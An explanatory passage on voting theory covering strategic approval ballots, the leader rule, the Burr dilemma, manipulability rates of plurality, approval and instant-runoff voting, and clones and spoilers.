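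The best number of candidates to approve depends on the polls. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 are numbered in the voter's order of preference. The table shows the totals for two sets of beliefs, with the pivot probabilities p12, p13 and p23 given as ratios.

| Candidate | Utility | Total if p12 : p13 : p23 = 3 : 2 : 5 | Total if p12 : p13 : p23 = 6 : 2 : 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 32 | 6 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 44 |
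| 2 | 6 | 3 × (−4) + 5 × 6 = 18 | 6 × (−4) + 2 × 6 = −12 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 × (−10) + 5 × (−6) = −50 | 2 × (−10) + 2 × (−6) = −32 |

With the ratios 3 : 2 : 5, candidate 2 is more likely to be in a close race with the voter's last choice than with the voter's favourite, so the voter marks candidates 1 and 2. With 6 : 2 : 2, the most likely close race is between the voter's top two, candidates 1 and 2. Marks for both would cancel out in that race, so the voter marks only candidate 1.

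With three candidates, a voter should mark their second choice if its utility, on a scale from 0 for the last choice to 10 for the favourite, is above 10 × p12 / (p12 + p23). This threshold is 3.75 for the first set of beliefs and 7.5 for the second, so the voter, whose second choice has a utility of 6, should mark it only under the first. The chance of a close race between candidates 1 and 3 doesn't matter, because a mark for candidate 2 can't change which of them is ahead.

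Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, show that a threshold of this type exists in a more exact model of three-candidate elections, where the number of voters is random. They also prove that the threshold approaches a fixed value as the electorate grows. This value is near the top of the scale when a race between the voter's first and second choices is much more likely than one between the second and last choices, and near the bottom when the race between the second and last choices is much more likely.

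With more candidates, a common shortcut is to approve everyone whose utility is at least the expected value of the election, which is the average of the candidates' utilities weighted by their chances of winning. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) uses this rule for strategic approval voters in its simulations. The rule follows from the general formula if each candidate has a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and p(i,j) is proportional to w(i) × w(j). The total for candidate i is then proportional to w(i) × (u(i) − expected value). The cut-off is the same for every candidate, so the ballot is always sincere.

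### The leader rule

Most voters have no idea what their pivot probabilities are, but many know who is first and second in the polls. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, showed that in a large enough electorate this can be all they need. The best ballot follows what he later called the **leader rule**:

- Mark every candidate you prefer to the expected winner.
- Mark the expected winner too if you prefer them to the expected runner-up.
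- Mark nobody else.

Laslier's model assumes that each mark has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so the result can differ slightly from what voters expect. A third-place candidate can tie for first only if both candidates ahead lose marks. That tie is more likely to be with the leader, because a tie with the runner-up would require the leader to fall below the runner-up. As the electorate grows, each candidate's most likely tie becomes overwhelmingly more likely than that candidate's other ties. The other ties then barely affect the voter's calculation, so the voter only has to compare each candidate with the leader, and the leader with the runner-up.

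Rob LeGrand had found the same rule in 2002, according to *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, a 2026 blog post by a supporter of approval voting. The post adds that a voter who names the right two front-runners but gets their order wrong still marks exactly one of them, and so has a say in the race most likely to matter.

The centre example shows how the leader rule works over several polls. Suppose an early poll puts Left first and Centre second, and all 100 voters apply the rule to this poll and every later one.

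| Expected first and second | Left's 40 mark | Right's 35 mark | Centre's 13 who lean left mark | Centre's 12 who lean right mark | Next poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, Centre | Left | Right, Centre | Centre | Centre, Right | Centre 60, Right 47, Left 40 |
| Centre, Right | Left, Centre | Right | Centre | Centre | Centre 65, Left 40, Right 35 |
| Centre, Left | Left | Right, Centre | Centre | Centre | Centre 60, Left 40, Right 35 |

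Right's supporters first mark Centre because they prefer Centre to the expected winner. Once Centre and Right are the front-runners, a mark for Centre would work against Right, so they withdraw it. Left's supporters meanwhile start marking Centre to keep Right out. That puts Left in second place, so Right's supporters mark Centre again and Left's supporters stop. The third poll has the same top two as the one before it, so nobody has a reason to change and the totals stay at Centre 60, Left 40 and Right 35.

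Centre's total of 60 is the number of voters who prefer Centre to Left, while Left's 40 and Right's 35 are the numbers who prefer each of them to Centre. Laslier proves that whenever the rule settles without ties, the winner's total is the number of voters who prefer the winner to the runner-up, and every other candidate's total is the number who prefer that candidate to the winner. If the first poll had asked for a single choice and shown Left 40, Right 35 and Centre 25, the totals would have settled one poll sooner. Polls don't always settle, even in electorates with a Condorcet winner.

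Strength of feeling does not matter here. A Right supporter who thinks Centre is nearly as bad as Left is still supposed to mark Centre. This follows from Laslier's assumption that the only uncertainty comes from independent recording errors, which almost cancel out in a large electorate. Polling errors are bigger and tend to affect many ballots in the same direction, so in practice one tie may be five times as likely as another, rather than millions of times. Strength of feeling then matters. A Right supporter who rates Right 10, Centre 1 and Left 0 should mark Centre only if a close race between Centre and Left is more than nine times as likely as one between Centre and Right.

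Centre can win even if some voters don't follow the rule. When its own supporters mark only Centre, it needs 16 voters from the other two camps to mark it as well.

### When a second mark defeats the first

Under instant runoff, ranking an extra candidate lower down can never hurt anyone ranked above, because the lower ranking counts only after everyone above it is out of the race. This property is called **later-no-harm**. Approval voting lacks it, and critics of approval voting regard that as its main strategic weakness.

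Brams and Fishburn's leading example is the 1970 race for a US Senate seat in New York, which the conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote, against 37% for Richard Ottinger and 24% for Charles Goodell, who were both more liberal. They cite an estimate that approval voting would have elected Goodell with about 59%, with Buckley and Ottinger on about 55% each. Ottinger supporters who approved Goodell would have helped to keep Buckley out but also to defeat Ottinger. If they had approved only Ottinger, the estimate suggests a very close race between him and Buckley.

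A **bullet vote** marks only one candidate when the rules allow more. Withholding a mark from a second choice to protect a favourite is a form of **burying**. In the split-majority example, the result depends on whether A's and B's supporters mark both candidates or only their favourite.

| | B's 26 mark A and B | B's 26 mark only B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's 27 mark A and B** | A 53, B 53, D 47: A and B tie | B 53, D 47, A 27: B wins |
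| **A's 27 mark only A** | A 53, D 47, B 26: A wins | D 47, A 27, B 26: D wins |

If B's supporters mark both A and B, A's supporters do better by marking only A, and the same holds with the camps reversed. But if both camps act on this, they elect D, the candidate they all like least. Even if just seven voters in each camp mark only their favourite, A and B get 46 approvals each and D wins with 47.

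The political scientist Jack Nagel named this the **Burr dilemma**, after the US presidential election of 1800. Each member of the Electoral College then had two votes of equal weight, and Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr, who had the same party's support, tied. In *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting*, Nagel (2006) treats the first four presidential elections as run under a variant of approval voting. He blames the tie less on miscalculation than on a strategic tension built into the method. He compares this tension to a game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. In a fuller 2007 statement, quoted by Smith and Smith, who favour range voting (where voters score every candidate), Nagel argues that each leader has an incentive to ask some supporters to approve no one else. If the other side retaliates, he adds, approval voting could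 in the extreme case turn back into plurality. Nagel concluded that researchers should give more attention to instant runoff.

As in Chicken, marking one name is not always the better choice for A's supporters, which limits the objection. If they expect B's camp to mark only B, they should mark both A and B, because B is much better for them than D. The table therefore has two stable outcomes. In each, one camp marks both candidates, the other marks only its own, and D loses.

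Myerson and Weber found the same pattern in a similar electorate, in which two camps of 30% each oppose a candidate with 40%. Under plurality, there is an equilibrium in which the majority stays divided and the minority's candidate wins clearly. Approval voting has no equivalent equilibrium for this electorate. If voters expected the minority's candidate to win, a close race between the majority's two candidates would be much less likely than a close race between one of them and the minority's candidate, so every majority voter would approve both.

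Weber explains that approval voting has a third equilibrium there, in which a third of the majority's voters mark both of its candidates and each of the three candidates gets votes from about 40% of the electorate. The minority's candidate then has a real chance of winning, though not a clear lead. In the split-majority example, the corresponding equilibrium requires 41 of the 53 majority voters to mark both, which gives each of the three candidates 47 votes.

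### Polls, endorsements and the limits of coordination

Supporters of approval voting reply that the two camps can use polls to see which candidate is stronger. In the split-majority example, this works if a poll shows A first, D second and B third. Under the leader rule, B's supporters then mark A as well, since they prefer A to D, while A's supporters mark only A. A wins 53 to 47.

The leader rule does not work from every starting point. Suppose D leads the first poll. All 53 majority voters then mark both A and B, who rise to 53 each. If the next poll puts A slightly ahead of B, with D third, each camp following the rule marks only its own candidate. D leads again with 47, and the cycle repeats.

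This cycle depends on two artificial features of the example. One is that D's 47 supporters have no preference between A and B. Suppose instead that 30 of them prefer A and 17 prefer B. When A and B are the front-runners, D's supporters have a reason to mark the one they prefer as well as D, and the next poll shows A 57, D 47 and B 43. From then on A leads D, and the totals settle at A 53, D 47 and B 43. In stating the dilemma, Nagel likewise assumes that neither of the two similar candidates gets votes from outside their shared group. That may be nearly true in a polarised election, where D's supporters may not bother to mark a lesser evil.

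The other artificial feature is that everyone reacts to each poll at once. Durand and colleagues simulated campaigns in which only some voters updated after each poll, and they took account of earlier polls as well as the latest. Under approval voting, these campaigns converged whenever there was a Condorcet winner. The simulations also allowed every possible order of preference, so voters outside the majority generally had a view about the majority's candidates.

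An endorsement can coordinate voters as a poll does. If B concedes to A and urges supporters to mark A too, or a party or newspaper makes clear which of the two is the main challenger to D, each camp knows whether it should mark both. Weber notes that candidates therefore have reason to campaign over who looks viable, under approval voting as well as plurality. But B has little incentive to concede while the two are level, and nobody can check how supporters vote in a secret ballot. The dilemma is worst when the last poll before election day is too close to call between A and B.

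Evidence on how often this happens is thin. In 1800 the electors were a small group of party loyalists, and Smith and Smith point out that the retaliation Nagel fears did not occur, since Jefferson and Burr both finished ahead of their opponents. In their own collection of past elections, they found one likely Burr dilemma under approval voting, in Portugal in 1986, and three elections in which strategic voters would have caused trouble under instant runoff. They concede that this is too few to settle the matter, and both counts rest on campaigners' guesses about how people would have voted under a different rule. Still, they conclude that votes can split under approval voting too, which is inconvenient for its other supporters.

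Instant-runoff voters do not face this dilemma, because their method satisfies later-no-harm, but they can be tempted to compromise, as Right's supporters were in the centre example. Approval voters can always safely mark their favourite, but they take a risk whether or not they also approve their second choice.

### How people fill in approval ballots

According to *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, there is virtually no research on strategic voting under approval voting outside the laboratory. The laboratory results are mixed. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues ran experimental elections in which voters' preferences fitted a one-dimensional spatial model. The theory that people choose the ballot with the best expected result predicted individual votes very well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly in two-round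 elections. They concluded that people vote strategically as long as the calculation isn't too demanding, and that participants voted sincerely under instant runoff. Dellis and Kröger, by contrast, found few sincere instant-runoff ballots in their experiment.

Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, reached a less favorable conclusion about approval voters. They gave 104 people recruited online a series of hypothetical elections with five candidates. Each candidate was worth a set amount to the participant, from a gain of 25 cents to a loss of a dollar. Participants saw the votes cast so far and knew whether zero, one or three voters were still to come.

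In the single-winner elections, only 25.6% of ballots maximised the participant's expected earnings. About a third marked every candidate who would earn the participant anything, and half marked only the top few of those. Marking only the top few is a rule of thumb that psychologists call "take the best", and it ignores the vote totals.

Participants marked too many candidates in some elections and too few in others. In one pair of elections, the best single-winner ballot marked only the top candidate, but 57.9% of participants marked two or three. In another election, a candidate who would cost them a dollar was tied for the lead with two others. When no voters were left, about three quarters of participants marked either their favourite alone or everyone they would profit from, and both ballots got the best result. When three voters were still to vote, the best ballot marked everyone except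 the costly candidate, including one who would earn them nothing, but only 17.3% of participants cast it.

That last choice is the defensive vote that Right's supporters cast under the leader rule when they mark Centre to stop Left. If few people see the need for it when money is at stake and the totals are on the screen, a candidate like Centre can't count on it from everyone. But the stakes were tiny, and the other voters' ballots had no campaign behind them, whereas parties and newspapers could tell real voters whom to mark. The experiment also had no second camp for participants to bargain with or retaliate against, so it has little bearing on the Burr dilemma.

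*Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment on elections with several winners, in which participants knew all the other votes. They still often failed to cast the best ballot and favoured their top candidates. The paper also cites two studies of approval ballots cast outside the laboratory. One concluded that many members of professional societies voted in their elections as if under plurality, marking only their favourite. The other found that people using the scheduling site Doodle approved more meeting times when they could see what others had chosen.

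*The Leader Rule in Approval Voting* cites an analysis of a St. Louis election that found a pattern closer to the leader rule. About 60% of the front-runners' supporters marked only one candidate, while over 80% of the voters who backed somebody else also marked a second. St. Louis sends the top two to a runoff, so the rule does not strictly apply there, and people who like a minor candidate may just like more candidates. Before the city adopted approval voting, Penn Today's *Proposition D seeks to remake St. Louis elections* (2020) quoted Nagel, who worried that narrowly supported winners could return if everybody who likes two candidates marks only one. He did not object to voters who approve of only one person.

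## Manipulability: how often a group of voters could change the result

A single ballot almost never decides a public election, but a few thousand people who change their ballots together sometimes could. Many researchers therefore compare voting rules by how often a group of voters could change the result. They find the winner, w, when everyone votes sincerely, then check whether the voters who prefer some other candidate, q, to w could elect q by changing their ballots while everyone else votes as before. If so, the election is **manipulable**. A rule's **coalitional manipulability** is the share of elections that are manipulable, including those in which nobody notices the opportunity.

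### Testing an election under each rule

Green-Armytage wrote a separate test for each voting rule because 99 voters can rank three candidates in 6⁹⁹ ways, which is too many to check.

Under plurality, the voters who prefer q to w can all vote for q. Those who put w first still vote for w, so q wins if q's backers outnumber them. In the centre example, Left wins with 40 first choices, but 60 voters prefer Centre to Left, so the election is manipulable.

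Under instant runoff, q must be the last candidate left, and the others can drop out in any order. That gives two orders with three candidates, six with four and 120 with six. For each order, the program checks round by round whether q's backers have enough votes to make the next candidate in that order finish last. Votes they give to another candidate stay with that candidate until it drops out. The centre example is manipulable here too, because six of Right's supporters can save Centre by ranking it first. The work grows quickly with the number of candidates. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) notes that deciding whether an instant-runoff election is manipulable is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

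Under approval voting, a voter can have several sincere ballots, so measuring manipulability requires an assumption about which one they cast. Green-Armytage assumed that sincere voters mark every candidate whose utility to them is above their average for all the candidates. To test whether strategic voting could elect a candidate q, he had all of q's backers mark only q.

Whether a group can change the result can depend on how highly voters are assumed to rate their second choice. In the centre example, if everyone rates their second choice at 3 out of 10, they all mark only their favourite. Left wins, but 60 voters could elect Centre instead. If everyone rates their second choice at 6, they all mark two names, and Centre wins with 100 marks against 53 for Left and 47 for Right. No group can then change the result. Centre would still have 60 marks if Left's 40 supporters stopped marking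 it, and 65 if Right's 35 did so instead.

### Elections built from American surveys

Green-Armytage ran these tests on three kinds of artificial election. One kind used the American National Election Studies, which ask people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. He took the surveys from presidential election years between 1968 and 2008, treated the ratings as utilities, and simulated a contest between every set of three, four, five or six politicians from the same year's survey. He reports 931 contests with three candidates and 1,553 with four. Respondents had no obvious reason to misreport their opinions, because the survey didn't decide who took office.

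| Candidates | Plurality | Approval voting | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.9% | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 78.6% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 85.9% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 69.6% | 88.2% | 22.1% |

Each percentage is the share of contests whose result some group of voters could have changed. All three rules become manipulable more often as candidates join, but instant runoff starts from a much lower level.

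The rules came in the same order in Green-Armytage's spatial model. With three candidates and 99 voters who differed along four dimensions, approval voting was manipulable in 47.2% of elections, plurality in 21.2% and instant runoff in 3.1%. When he placed everyone on a single line, instant runoff was manipulable in 17.1% of elections with three candidates. With six candidates, the figures were 73.3% for instant runoff, 84.9% for plurality and 96.1% for approval voting. The centre squeeze probably explains why instant runoff did much worse on a line, but few real electorates fit on one.

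Green-Armytage also simulated voters with random preferences. With 999 voters and three candidates, plurality and approval voting were manipulable every time and instant runoff 16.6% of the time. Such elections are nearly tied, so a plurality winner has about a third of the first choices, while about half the voters prefer a particular rival. Real electorates are seldom so evenly divided.

### Compromising and burying

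Green-Armytage also tested two tactics on their own. To test compromising, he had all of q's backers rank q first or add a mark for q, and leave the rest of the ballot alone. To test burying, he had them rank w last or withdraw their marks from w. The results for the four-candidate survey contests are:

| Tactic | Plurality | Approval voting | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50.5% | 78.6% | 7.9% |
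| Compromising | 50.6% | 33.2% | 4.4% |
| Burying | 0% | 69.2% | 0% |

(Compromising is the only useful tactic under plurality, so its two figures should be equal. Random tie-breaking probably explains the small difference.)

The zeros hold in every possible election. Under plurality, a voter who wants to replace w has not voted for w, so there is no support to withdraw. Under instant runoff, that voter ranks w below every candidate they like better. The ballot counts for w only after all of those candidates have been eliminated, so withdrawing support from w cannot elect any of them.

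A similar argument shows that any election a group could manipulate under instant runoff is also manipulable under plurality, whatever the data. Suppose plurality is safe, meaning that for every rival q, the plurality winner w has more first choices than there are voters who prefer q to w. Under instant runoff, only those voters' ballots can count for q while w is still in the race, so q always trails w and is eliminated before w. Green-Armytage gives this proof for compromising, and the reasoning also covers pushover and any other tactic that q's backers might try.

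Approval voting has no such relationship with plurality. The centre example is manipulable under plurality but not under approval voting if second choices rate 6, while some other electorates are manipulable under approval voting but not under plurality.

### German surveys and real ballots

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman applied the same test to 54 rules. Their main source was the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German survey in which people rate politicians. From 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, with a median of about 1,000 respondents, they built 126,637 three-candidate elections. They scored each rule's resistance to strategy as the share of elections in which no group of voters could change the result.

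Instant runoff scored .980, plurality .775 and approval voting .719. Instant runoff tied with a hybrid that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff. Only drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice did better, with a perfect score.

The German and American data therefore agree about instant runoff, but the gap between approval voting and plurality is much smaller in the German data. In three-candidate contests, approval voting was 29 percentage points more manipulable than plurality in the American data and less than 6 points more in the German data. One likely reason is that the American analysis included only respondents who ranked all the candidates without ties, while the German one kept people who rated two candidates equally. A voter who rates two candidates equally has no reason to withdraw approval from one to help the other.

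*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (François Durand, 2025) uses Netflix film ratings and rankings from 162 political elections, each with small random variations. No group of voters could manipulate instant runoff in 95.9% of the Netflix cases and 96.3% of the political ones. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) reports that, in the Netflix data, instant runoff was manipulable in fewer than 12% of cases at every field size from three to eleven candidates, while plurality became manipulable more often as candidates were added. Neither study covers approval voting. Most of the political ballots were incomplete, so Durand filled in the missing rankings at random.

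Durand also explains why instant runoff resists manipulation so well. He calls a candidate a **Super Condorcet Winner** if, in every group of remaining candidates that includes them, they have more than an equal share of first choices. That means more than half against any one rival, more than a third in any group of three, and so on. Such a candidate is never last in a count, so instant runoff elects them. Voters who prefer another candidate q can't change this by voting strategically, because their sincere ballots don't count for the Super Condorcet Winner while q is in the race. Instant runoff is therefore not manipulable when there is a Super Condorcet Winner, and Durand found one in 94% of the Netflix cases and 96% of the political ones.

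He illustrates the difference from plurality with a simple model. A share θ of voters all have the same ranking, and the rest have random ones. With m candidates, the candidate at the top of the shared ranking, w, gets θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first choices, while (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer any given rival. Plurality is manipulable if the second quantity is larger, which happens when

θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

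Plurality's threshold is one seventh with three candidates and approaches one third as the field grows. In a large electorate, plurality is almost always manipulable below this threshold and almost never above it. Instant runoff's threshold is zero, because any θ above zero gives w more than an equal share of first choices in every group of candidates.

### Which approval ballot is sincere?

Green-Armytage's results for approval voting depend heavily on treating one sincere ballot as the honest one. Suppose a group elects q by withdrawing its marks from w. Each member could instead keep only the marks for candidates they prefer to w. The marks for q remain, and every other total stays the same or falls, so q still wins. These ballots are all sincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense.

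Every successful use of burying in the approval column is therefore possible with sincere ballots. Burying alone worked in 49.5% of the three-candidate survey contests, and 57.8% were manipulable by some strategy. Some of the other manipulable contests require insincere ballots, such as ones that approve a second choice but not the favourite.

Approval voters who cast sincere ballots aren't being dishonest, but some can still change the winner by marking fewer names, and those who marked two may regret it. Green-Armytage and colleagues say voting theorists have not agreed on what sincere disapproval means. They chose the above-average rule because it seemed as straightforward as any.

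The comparison with plurality depends more on how sincere voters are assumed to vote. If Green-Armytage had assumed that they mark only their favourite, the sincere winner would have been the plurality winner, and q's backers could have elected q in the same contests as under plurality. Approval's figure would then have fallen from 57.8% to 28.9%, so the data do not establish that approval voting is more manipulable than plurality. Instant runoff has a lower figure than approval voting under either assumption.

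### Information, coordination and retaliation

The test assumes that q's backers know exactly how everyone else will fill in their ballots. To see how much this matters, Green-Armytage checked how often they could succeed simply by all putting q at the top and w at the bottom. In the survey data, this worked in nearly every manipulable contest under plurality and approval voting, but in only 60% of those under instant runoff. He suggests that many of the remaining instant runoff contests need pushover, which depends on accurate numbers and the right division of votes. More realistic assumptions about information would therefore make instant runoff look better relative to the other two rules.

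*Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) models individual voters with incomplete information by limiting what a neural network receives as input. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) reports that similar work studied committee-sized elections, with up to 21 voters and six candidates. Large enough networks learned to manipulate every rule tested, knowing only which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. Some rules were harder to manipulate than plurality.

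Coordination is a larger obstacle in public elections. Durand cites a result by the computer scientist Lirong Xia that applies to many common rules when voters have random preferences. The chance that a group of at most B people can change the result is roughly proportional to B/√n, where n is the number of voters. The same small group is therefore about a tenth as likely to succeed in an electorate 100 times larger. Manipulating a large election takes thousands of people, and a party, a poll or a newspaper would have to coordinate them.

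The test also stops after one move, so it counts an election as manipulable when one camp in the Burr dilemma could gain by no longer approving the other camp's candidate, even though the candidate both camps like least would win if the other camp retaliated. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that they left out how easily other voters could block a strategy, whether it could backfire, and whether group members might be tempted to defect to another candidate.

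Green-Armytage examined what happens if groups keep responding to one another. If there is a Condorcet winner, each of the three rules has some set of ballots that no group can profitably change, and every such set elects the Condorcet winner. If there is none, no result is stable, because some majority always prefers another candidate and can elect that candidate by putting them first or, under approval voting, approving only them. So an election is always manipulable when it has a Condorcet winner and the rule elects someone else. The centre example is such a case under plurality and instant runoff. In the manipulability figures, it counts the same as a case where a minority can overturn a majority's choice.

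Manipulability rates also count a voter who would gain almost nothing the same as one who would gain a great deal. Eggers and Nowacki's estimates for individual voters account for the size of the gain, and on average they also favour instant runoff over plurality.

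## Vote splitting: what similar candidates do to each other's chances

The manipulability figures are for a fixed list of candidates, but changing the list can also change the result. **Vote splitting** occurs when candidates who appeal to the same voters divide those voters' support, which can let someone most of them like less win. In the split-majority example, D wins under plurality with 47 votes because A and B divide the other 53. If B withdraws and B's 26 supporters vote for A, A wins 53 to 47. If A withdraws instead, B wins by the same margin.

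### Spoilers and clones

A **spoiler** is a losing candidate whose withdrawal would change the winner. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) uses this definition, and the Center for Election Science defines the *spoiler effect* in nearly the same way. In the split-majority example, A and B are each a spoiler for the other. Vote splitting doesn't always produce a spoiler, though. If A had 38 supporters, B 37 and D 25, the majority would still be split between A and B, but A would win whether or not B ran.

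The idea of a clone is stricter. Candidates are **clones** if no voter ranks anyone else between them, a definition that *Split Cycle* (2020) takes from a 1987 paper by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. A and B are clones, since their supporters put both above D and D's supporters have no preference between A and B. A rule is **independent of clones** if removing one clone never changes the result, except that another clone may win in its place.

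Plurality fails this test only when voters disagree about which clone is better. If all 53 majority voters preferred A to B, B would get no votes and A would win. Goto (2026) proves in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* that adding a clone whom every voter ranks just below the original never changes a plurality result. Among rules that treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike and give consistent results when two electorates merge, only plurality has this property.

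The damage from vote splitting grows with the number of similar candidates. Green-Armytage considers a group of voters who divide evenly among n similar candidates while everyone else backs a single opponent. Under plurality, the opponent wins with more than 1/(n + 1) of the vote, which is a third against two similar candidates and a sixth against five.

### Why instant runoff is immune to clones but not to spoilers

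Suppose X and Y are clones, and every voter ranks all the candidates. While both remain in an instant-runoff count, their combined ballots are exactly those X would have if Y had not run. If another candidate is last, behind both X and Y, that candidate would also be last if X had all of those ballots. When officials eliminate one clone, all of its ballots pass to the other, and the count continues as if only one had run. Officials therefore eliminate the other candidates in the same order with or without Y.

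According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), the single transferable vote was the only well-known rule Tideman examined that passed his test. With one seat, this rule is the same as instant runoff. The proof requires voters to rank both clones, because ballots that rank only one can be exhausted.

Under instant runoff, a candidate who isn't an exact clone of another can be a spoiler, a loser whose presence changes who wins. Right is a spoiler in the centre example. Left wins, but if Right had not run, Right's 35 supporters would have ranked Centre first, and Centre would have beaten Left 60 to 40.

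Centre and Right are near-clones, because 87 of the 100 voters rank them next to each other. Delemazure (2026) studies such pairs in *Independence of Approximate Clones*. With three candidates and no ties, if at most a third of voters rank the third candidate between two near-clones, at least one of the pair can withdraw without changing the instant-runoff result. In the centre example that candidate is Centre, so Right can still be a spoiler. With four or more candidates, there is no guarantee that either can withdraw without changing the result, however few voters rank someone between them.

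Instant runoff still does much better than plurality on real ballots. Delemazure analysed 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where parties often run several candidates for the same multi-seat council ward. No election had a pair of exact clones, even from the same party. When Delemazure counted the ballots as if there were one seat, the winner would have stayed the same whichever losing candidate withdrew in 93% of the elections under instant runoff, against 68% under plurality. The analysis used only ballots that ranked every candidate, so it leaves out the voters whose incomplete rankings weaken instant runoff's protection.

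### The argument over the word "spoiler"

Advocates of instant runoff dispute the definition of a spoiler. The best-known case is the 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, in which Democrat Mary Peltola beat two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) calls Palin a spoiler because Begich would have beaten Peltola if Palin had not run. It adds that such cases are rare in American ranked-choice elections.

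Hutchinson rejects the spoiler label in *Defining the spoiler effect*, an article for FairVote, arguing that the spoiler effect occurs only when a majority bloc divides its votes and so helps a minority's candidate to win. Many of Begich's supporters ranked Peltola second, so Hutchinson sees no united Republican bloc for Palin to divide. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) offers a different defence. It argues that Palin was a major candidate, and that instant runoff lets supporters of minor candidates, but not supporters of other major candidates, help choose between the leaders.

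Instant runoff has almost no spoilers by Hutchinson's definition because of how it counts votes. If a majority ranks the same group of candidates above everyone else, its ballots stay within the group until one member holds them all and wins. Right is not a spoiler in this sense, because 13 of Centre's supporters prefer Left to Right, but Right's candidacy still leaves its own supporters with their last choice.

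Hutchinson also argues that under any electoral system, the winner depends on who runs. That is close to true, but how often the set of candidates changes the winner varies enormously between voting rules.

### Does approval voting have spoilers?

The Center for Election Science says that approval voting "stops the spoiler effect". The argument is that each candidate's total counts only the marks for that candidate, so removing a loser from the ballots leaves every other total unchanged and the same candidate wins. *Three Unique Virtues of Approval Voting* (Horn, 2024) lists this property among the rule's main advantages, using Arrow's name for it, the **independence of irrelevant alternatives**, which means that the collective choice between two candidates depends only on how voters compare those two.

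The argument depends on voters marking the remaining candidates exactly as before. This assumption fails if they judge candidates relative to the field. Under the above-average rule, a voter who rates three candidates 10, 6 and 0 marks the first two. If a candidate the voter rates 9 enters, the average rises from 5.33 to 6.25, and the voter stops marking the candidate rated 6.

This can change who wins. Suppose 60 voters rate P at 10, Q at 6 and R at 0, and 40 rate R at 10, Q at 6 and P at 0. Everyone marks their favourite and Q, so Q wins with 100 marks to P's 60 and R's 40. Then S enters, and 50 of P's supporters rate S at 9, while everyone else rates S at 0. Those 50 now mark P and S but not Q, and the others vote as before, so P wins with 60 marks to 50 each for Q and S and 40 for R.

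| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without S | 60 | 100 | 40 | |
| With S | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

P now wins, and S is a spoiler even though approval voting counted every ballot correctly.

An unpopular entrant can have the opposite effect. Suppose a voter approves every candidate they rate above the average. If they rate three candidates 10, 4 and 0, they approve only the first. A fourth candidate rated 0 lowers the average from 4.67 to 3.5, so the voter also approves the candidate rated 4.

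*Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Maniquet and Mongin, 2014) gives a condition under which the advocates' claim is exactly right. If every voter sorts the candidates into two classes and is indifferent within each, approval voting satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is also the only method that does so while treating voters equally and respecting any preference or indifference they all share. The theorem doesn't apply if any voter has three levels of preference, such as one who rates candidates 10, 6 and 0.

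Advocates can reply that many voters apply a fixed standard, such as whether a candidate would do the job acceptably, regardless of who else is running. Some voters probably do, but a fixed standard serves them less well as the field shrinks. Suppose all 53 majority voters in the split-majority example mark A and B, and D then withdraws. If they go on marking both, they have no say in which of the two wins, and it is unlikely that most of them would accept that.

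In the Burr dilemma, D can win because A's and B's supporters each vote only for their own favourite. If B had withdrawn, B's supporters would presumably have voted for A, who would have won. B is then a spoiler under approval voting for the same reason as under plurality.

Voters who follow the leader rule react less to changes in the field than voters who compare each candidate with the average. They judge candidates only against the two front-runners, so a minor entrant doesn't change which other candidates they approve, though an entrant who reaches the top two might.

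### How often a candidate would gain by quitting

Green-Armytage measured how often at least one losing candidate could get a result they preferred by withdrawing alone, which he calls **strategic exit**. He used the spatial model with four dimensions and 99 voters, all voting sincerely. Candidates most preferred to win themselves, and otherwise preferred winners closer to their own position.

| Candidates running | Plurality | Instant runoff |
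|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 6.0% |
| 9 | 43.4% | 15.1% |
| 15 | 54.6% | 29.8% |
| 35 | 65.4% | 64.0% |

The gap is wide with an ordinary number of candidates but almost disappears with 35. With 99 voters and 35 candidates, the average candidate is the first choice of about three voters, so the order of the early eliminations is probably close to arbitrary.

In an earlier version of Green-Armytage's paper, candidates could also quit together. With nine candidates and 29 voters, some group of one or more candidates could gain by leaving in 68.4% of plurality elections and 22.8% of instant-runoff elections.

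Minimax does much better than either. It elects the candidate who beats every rival one on one (the Condorcet winner) if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Under minimax, a loser had a reason to quit in only 0.8% of nine-candidate elections. When there is a Condorcet winner, a loser can't change the result by quitting, because the winner still beats every remaining rival.

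Green-Armytage also looked at **strategic entry**, where someone joins a race, loses and still gets a result they prefer. He started with two candidates and a pool of outsiders, any one of whom could enter. Even with 35 outsiders, one of them could gain by entering in only 3.0% of plurality elections and 0.4% of instant-runoff elections. Entrants tend to take votes from whoever is closest to them, which usually hurts the candidate they prefer.

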